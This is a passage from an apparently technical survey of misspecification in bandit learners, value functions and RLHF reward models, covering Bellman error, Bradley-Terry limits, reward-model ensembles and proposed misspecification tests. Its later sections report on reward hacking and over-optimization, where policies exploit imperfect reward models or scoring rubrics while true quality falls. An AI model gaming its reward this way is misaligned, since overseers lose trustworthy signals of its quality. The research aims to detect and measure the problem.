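For any other arm, about half the features match the good arm's and half do not, so their contributions nearly cancel. With a probability of at least 95%, the model's prediction is within 0.02 of zero for every one of the other arms. The uniform error is therefore at most 0.02, but choosing a wrong arm loses 0.1 per round, at least five times as much. (The ratio is below √1,000 ≈ 32 because of a logarithmic factor that depends on the number of arms.)

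The learner does not know which arm is the good one, and the features do not help it search. Every wrong arm has an average reward of zero, whichever arm is the good one, so a trial can rule out only the arm that the learner tried. Even without noise, the learner would need about half a million trials on average to find the good arm. With only four arms, it could try each one, which is why the bounds for small numbers of arms depend on √K instead of √d.

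Recent results, including the √d · ε guarantee from *Interactive Machine Learning*, keep the same dependence on ε. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues for contexts that depend on earlier ones, such as a patient's changing symptoms. It avoids a permanent loss because the misspecification comes from its own approximation of how often different contexts occur, and the algorithm can calculate an upper bound on that error and reduce it as data accumulates. Its total regret therefore grows only like d√T, apart from a logarithm and a factor for how slowly the contexts change. An analyst whose model class lacks a relevant feature has no such bound, and more data of the same kind does not reduce the error.

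## Do the tests carry over to value functions and to reward models trained on human preferences?

In the problems so far, the algorithm receives the reward for one choice and then moves on to an unrelated context. Many learned models make harder predictions. A value function predicts the total reward over many future steps, and a reward model for a chatbot predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Tests that compare earned rewards carry over to value functions fairly well, but tests on prediction errors have a new difficulty. Researchers have studied the failures of preference models in some detail, but mostly with simulated raters and without a formal test to detect them.

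### Why an exact value function can look wrong

Suppose the doctor now sees each patient twice. Half of all patients respond to the first treatment. The reward is 1 for these patients, who recover at the second visit, and 0 for the rest, who do not. The true value is 0.5 at the first visit. At the second, it is 1 for patients who responded and 0 for the others.

Learning algorithms usually train a value function on its own predictions for later states. The target for the first visit is the reward received there plus the value function's prediction for the patient's next state. The difference between target and prediction is the temporal-difference residual, δ. The Bellman error is the average of δ over all possible next states. A value function with no Bellman error in any state is exactly right.

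For the doctor's patients, a prediction of 0.5 at the first visit is exact. But the next value is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so δ is either −0.5 or +0.5 and the mean squared residual is 0.25. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general formula. Without its discount factor, for a state s, an action a and a next state s′, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2\mid s,a]=\big(\text{Bellman error}\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}\big(V(s')\mid s,a\big),$$

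where V(s′) is the model's own prediction for the next state.

Reward noise also inflates squared residuals in a bandit problem, but by the same amount for every model, so it cancels when comparing two models. For value functions, the variance term depends on the model. It is small for any model that predicts similar values for all next states, even if those predictions are wrong.

| Predicted values: first visit, responders, non-responders | Mean squared residual, summed over both visits | Squared Bellman error, summed over both visits |
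|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 0 (exact) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second model has half the squared residual of the exact one, and no other choice of three values gives a lower one. A model that ignores the patient's response has the same squared residual as the exact model. An analyst who subtracted one model's residuals from another's, as ModCB does, would prefer the wrong model, and data from more patients would only strengthen that preference.

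### A second draw of the next state

*Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) calls this difficulty by its common name, the double-sampling problem. The name comes from the standard remedy. If the algorithm could draw two independent next states after the same state and action, it could multiply the two residuals instead of squaring one. For the exact model, the product is +0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half, so it correctly averages zero. ModCB's estimator uses the same idea when it multiplies only different records.

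*Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that two independent draws of the next state from the same state and action give an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error for any fixed function, even if the function class contains nothing close to the true value function. A misspecification test needs an estimate that stays unbiased in that case. A programmer can get the second draw by resetting a simulator, but a doctor can't return a patient to their condition before treatment. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) describes double sampling as impractical for real-world problems for this reason.

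A second model can partly replace the second draw. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) describes this approach, which rests on the identity

$$x^2=\max_h\,(2xh-h^2).$$

Let δ be the Bellman error estimated from a single sampled transition, and let h be a helper model that takes only the current state and action as input. The algorithm can estimate the average of 2δh − h² from single transitions because δ is not squared, so its noise averages out.

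The helper can detect only errors that its class can express. In the table's second row, the model is too low by 0.25 for responders and too high by 0.25 for non-responders. A helper that can tell the two groups apart recovers the full 0.0625. If it must output one number for both groups, the best number is zero, and the model appears perfect. ModCB similarly cannot detect bias that both of its classes share.

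### Inherent Bellman error

The usual multi-step counterpart of bias is the inherent Bellman error. Let $\mathcal F_h$ be the class of value functions available at step h, and let $\mathcal T f$ be the average training target that a next-step function f produces. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{BE}}=\max_h\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal F_{h+1}}\;\inf_{g\in\mathcal F_h}\;\sup_{s,a}\;\big|g(s,a)-(\mathcal T f)(s,a)\big|.$$

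For each function f that the algorithm might use for the next step, let g be the model closest to f's average target. The inherent Bellman error is the largest gap between g and that target over all f, states, actions and steps. It is a worst-case error in units of reward, so it resembles the uniform error ε more than B.

It also requires more than realizability. The true value function is unknown during learning, so the class must also represent the targets that its wrong functions produce. Enlarging the class can therefore increase ε_BE. A class that contains only the true value function for each step has no inherent Bellman error, but if we add one wrong function at the second step, its target at the first step may have no close match, which makes the error positive. In a bandit problem, by contrast, enlarging the class never increases B. This difference removes part of the reason for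 Mod-IGW's response to a failed test.

Errors accumulate from the last step back to the first. Suppose a treatment lasts ten visits, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and ε_BE is 0.01. With unlimited data and the best possible fit, the prediction for the tenth visit is off by at most 0.01. The target for the ninth visit includes that error, and fitting to it may add another 0.01. The prediction for the first visit can therefore be off by 0.1, and a policy that follows these predictions loses at most twice that, 0.2, over the ten visits.

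Ordinary regression does not guarantee the smallest worst-case error, and the resulting error can be far larger. If each fit doubled the error from the previous fit before adding its own 0.01, the first prediction could be off by about 10, as much as the largest possible total reward. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) presents an algorithm for linear functions that makes errors add up instead of multiplying by working directly on the models' parameters, but this makes the computation harder.

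Even then, the bias leaves a permanent loss, as in bandits. When the inherent Bellman error is positive, the regret bound in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) has two extra terms, both of which grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) has a term of the same kind for problems in which the randomness does not depend on the algorithm's actions. These results bound the loss but give no way to detect it. The multi-step algorithm in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* again takes the level of misspecification as a known input.

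### Tests for multi-step learners

A test on earned reward avoids double sampling because it uses only the total reward of each episode (one complete course of treatment) and no residuals. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* uses such a test. Each learning agent has a claimed bound of $\hat d\sqrt n$ on its total regret after $n$ episodes. The test checks this bound against the other agents' rewards, much as regret balancing does. If the bound fails, the algorithm keeps the agent and doubles $\hat d$.

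For example, suppose an agent with $\hat d=1$ averages 0.60 over 10,000 episodes and another agent averages 0.68. With $\hat d=1$, the first agent should lose at most 0.01 per episode, which cannot explain the difference even with 0.01 allowed for chance on each side. Doubling $\hat d$ three times raises this limit to 0.08 and removes the contradiction. But if the agent's loss comes from a permanent bias, the test fails again after four times as many episodes, because the limit has fallen to 0.04.

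A failed test shows that the agent learns more slowly than claimed, but a biased model class is only one possible reason. When the paper's experiments choose between step sizes, for example, the likely cause of a failure is bad tuning.

*Online Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2020) chooses between nested model classes with a wrapper around existing algorithms that have regret guarantees. It explains that methods such as ModCB's do not transfer directly because they need an exploration policy known to be good, such as picking arms at random, but in reinforcement learning some rewarding states appear only after a particular sequence of actions. With four treatments and ten visits, random choices follow a given sequence about once in a million courses of treatment. A wrong class can also treat different states as the same, so a policy can look strong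 when measured with that class even though a much better one exists.

Safe-FALCON's comparison with past rewards could use episode totals in the same way, but its threshold comes from a proof about one-step decisions, so a multi-step version would need a new proof. Mod-IGW's comparison of policy values would be harder to extend, because inverse probability weights multiply over steps. If a policy chose each action with probability 0.2, a course of five visits would have a weight of 3,125.

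### How a reward model learns from human choices

Many chatbots learn from human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model r gives every answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{answer 1 wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should be preferred 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

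In bandit terms, the prompt is the context, each possible answer is an arm, and the language model is the policy. Weakening the penalty is a little like raising γ, because the policy then follows the scores more closely. This is only an analogy, since FALCON+ derives γ from a bound on estimation variance, while RLHF experiments often use a fixed penalty chosen because it worked in practice.

In the basic version of RLHF, raters compare only answers from the original model. When a developer also collects comparisons from the updated model and refits the reward model, the loop is the same as the bandit algorithm's.

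### What more labels do not fix

More labels reduce the error from having seen too few comparisons, but not the error that arises if the Bradley-Terry model has the wrong form. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of cycles, which arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is 20 percentage points off however many labels are collected.

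Differences between raters cause a less visible error. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. Everyone picks the answer they value more, so A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, but A's average value is 0.6 and B's is 0.9. With two answers, the Bradley-Terry model can match the 60% win rate exactly, so comparing predicted with observed choices would not reveal the error. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the hidden types of rater and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

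*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) builds on an earlier general result for hidden differences, which is that if pairs are drawn uniformly, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate, not their average value. The paper's experiments train language models to predict outcomes, and most candidates came from the model's own predictions. With these candidates, the ranking departed even from the average win rate in 107 of 153 conditions. The policy that collects the data therefore affects what the model learns, as it does for a misspecified bandit model.

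The third source of lasting error is a change in the language model's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that no reward model in the class matches human judgment exactly. Even unlimited labels on the original answers then lead to the reward model that is best for those answers, which is generally not the best one for the answers the updated language model gives. The step-function example has the same structure, with a straight line in place of a neural network.

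### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

One way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several and see how much their scores differ. This detects errors that vary between models, such as those caused by different random starts, but misses errors that all the models make.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a shared part and an individual part. For J models with independent individual errors, they get

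$$\text{error variance of the average}=\text{shared}+\frac{\text{individual}}{J},\qquad \text{disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\times\text{individual},$$

where "shared" and "individual" stand for the variances of the two parts. The next table applies these formulas to two ensembles of five models. Every single model has the same error variance, 0.05.

| | Mostly shared errors | Only individual errors |
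|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 0.04 | 0 |
| Individual variance | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Disagreement | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Error variance of the average score | 0.042 | 0.01 |

The ensemble that disagrees less has about four times the error. Its agreement reflects a common mistake.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method using only the scores can solve this. Suppose every model wrongly adds 0.3 to the score of a long answer. The scores would be identical if long answers really were better by 0.3. Telling the two cases apart requires either outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption about the errors.

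Evidence from real reward models fits this account. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. When one model picked the best of several answers, models that had started from the same pretrained network also overrated that answer, while models from different pretrained networks were better at exposing the mistake. In Afrin and Shihab's newer audit, four reward models together reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

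Ensembles still help somewhat. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the judges picked one answer per problem. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). This is a narrow test, because only 3% of the language model's answers were right. No other way of combining the five scores was clearly better than their plain average.

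### Over-optimization in experiments

If training pushes too hard against an imperfect reward model, the score keeps rising while the real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization. Measuring it with human raters is expensive, so in 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a large "gold" reward model to stand in for the raters. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy model is trained on those labels, and the experimenter can compare the two models' scores at any time. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more training data reduce over-optimization.

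Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used this set-up to study repeated data collection. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, refitted the proxy, and trained the policy again. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

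After one round, policies that had moved far from the original model had negative gold scores. Four rounds avoided this collapse when each round started from the original model, but improvements began to level off after three, and every design still showed some over-optimization. The remaining over-optimization could be due to bias, but the experiment cannot establish that. Each round added only 1,000 prompts, and keeping the data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest batch, which suggests that limited data still caused much of the error.

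That comparison is also relevant to FALCON+, which discards older records to keep its data independent, because pooling all the records worked better in the RLHF simulation. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting from the original model in every round was the most robust choice. Policies that carried on from the previous round sometimes went badly wrong and never recovered, even with a better reward model.

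A reward model can also be adapted to a changing policy without collecting new labels. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons and give more weight to those whose answers the current policy is likely to produce. In a summarization task with three seeds, their method had a 73.6% win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold model, compared with 62.9% for standard training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the policy's current answers during training and reports faster progress on the true reward.

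It is less clear that the weighting causes the gain for Ackermann and colleagues, because their method also resets parts of the training state and measures the penalty from the latest stage's policy instead of the original one. They tested these changes separately, with one seed each.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| With resets only | 60.0% |
| With the new penalty only | 67.5% |
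| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new penalty accounts for most of the improvement. The weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001 to limit their variance, which turns a ratio of a billion into about 1.02. The experiment supports keeping the policy close to where the reward model has data, but it gives less evidence about correcting the model's bias.

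This closeness may also explain why refitting to the new policy's data helped here but hurt in the step-function example. In that example, the next policy jumped to contexts where the old one had hardly ever tried arm 1, and the penalty in RLHF discourages such a jump.

### Choosing which answers to compare

If ensemble disagreement measures estimation variance, it should at least show where more labels would help. In the first careful test of this, Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used disagreement to select comparisons from real human data and found no significant improvement. On synthetic data, where they knew the noise exactly, the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the model's error.

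Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a very different result in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their 9-billion-parameter language model writes sixteen answers to each prompt. The reward model has 100 small networks on top of a common base, and the algorithm requests a judgment on the pair of answers these networks disagree about most. With fewer than 20,000 judgments, it matched a standard method that used 200,000 judgments of the original model's answers. Part of this gain comes from updating the policy continuously, not from the choice of pairs.

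The experiment simulated its raters with a much larger reward model, trained on real human feedback. This model scored both answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the scores into random choices. The form of the preference model was therefore correct by construction, and the raters did not differ from one another. The reward model could still be biased, since it was smaller than the simulator. But the 100 networks share a base, so they may also share its errors, and the selection rule would then have no basis for choosing comparisons that would reveal them.

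The same caution applies to the paper's projection that a million labels will do the work of a billion. It extends a fitted curve of the form

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where w is the win rate against the original model after n choices. The curve approaches 100% as n grows, which leaves no room for an error that more data cannot remove. A permanent bias would make it flatten out earlier, and the data so far may not extend far enough to show this.

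Asghari and colleagues also describe earlier online methods whose performance collapses after some training. One remedy is to return to a policy saved before the collapse, which resembles Safe-FALCON's fallback policy. They got better results by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which prevents the collapse without changing the reward model's form. At least some of these collapses therefore seem to come from the training procedure, and a test that treated every drop in reward as evidence of bias would have misidentified their cause.

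### Has anyone run a misspecification test on a preference model?

Developers most often check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead if the benchmark's answers differ from those the current policy produces.

Accuracy can also change very little when there is a real fault. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reversed some of the training labels at random, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% were reversed. Random reversals move the rate at which an answer is preferred towards 50% without changing which answer is preferred more often. For example, a true rate of 73% becomes about 68%, so a model fitted to the corrupted labels still tends to order the two answers correctly. The gap between the scores of preferred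 and rejected answers shrank steadily and was a better warning sign.

Another option is to audit saved checkpoints. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an AI agent to search a series of checkpoints for the point at which a policy began to exploit its scoring rules. The agent succeeded in three case studies by narrowing down the interval in which a suspicious pattern first appeared. In a fourth, it looked only at the first and last checkpoints, which can reveal an exploit but not when it began. The successful cases mostly involved visible habits, such as repeated words or templates, and the method does not control the rate of false alarms.

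*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) studies formal tests of the Bradley-Terry form. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a broader test. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C about 78% of the time. A much larger family of models, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise, implies only that A beats C at least 70% of the time. The paper reports significant violations of this weaker condition for every language model and dataset tested, which also rules out the Bradley-Terry form.

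Those preferences came from language models, though, not people. The test needs reliable win rates for all three pairs, and asking a language model the same question hundreds of times to get them is cheap. Using human raters would be far more expensive.

A limited search of preprints found no study that formally tests a language reward model for misspecification by checking its predictions against fresh human choices on the current policy's answers. There are less formal comparisons with human judgment. For example, *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) compares three reward models for robots with human rankings of the robots' attempts. Agreement fell steadily as the tasks came to depend on finer details of execution.

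A basic version of the missing test would be easy to set up. Suppose the reward model predicts that raters will choose the answer it scores higher in 80% of 400 new comparisons, and they choose it in only 68%. If the prediction were correct, chance would typically move the result by about 2 points, so a gap of 12 would be strong evidence against the model. With only 25 comparisons, chance would typically move it by about 8 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence. Ackermann and colleagues call fresh human comparisons costly and time-consuming, but the test would need only a few hundred, compared with the tens of thousands used for training.

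It would be harder to tell whether a gap comes from bias or from too few labels. Safe-FALCON can separate the two only because it knows ξ, and theory does not provide a precise enough value of ξ for large neural networks. For example, the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is proportional to the largest weight that any comparison can receive, which can be very large when the policy has moved far. An analyst could instead refit the model on half of the labels and see whether the gap widens. If it hardly changes, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to close it.

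Afrin and Shihab propose a certificate for the error of an ensemble, which is the nearest thing to a formal guarantee. It uses two outside measures of quality, because noise in a single measure looks like an error that all the models share. Multiplying the ensemble's deviations from the two measures removes that noise if the measures err independently, just as sampling a second next state does for a value function. They tried it on mathematics problems, where one measure was whether the answer was correct. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated error variance was about 0.017, but the margin for chance was about 0.61, so the certificate ruled out nothing. They estimate that a useful margin would require about 100,000 pairs.
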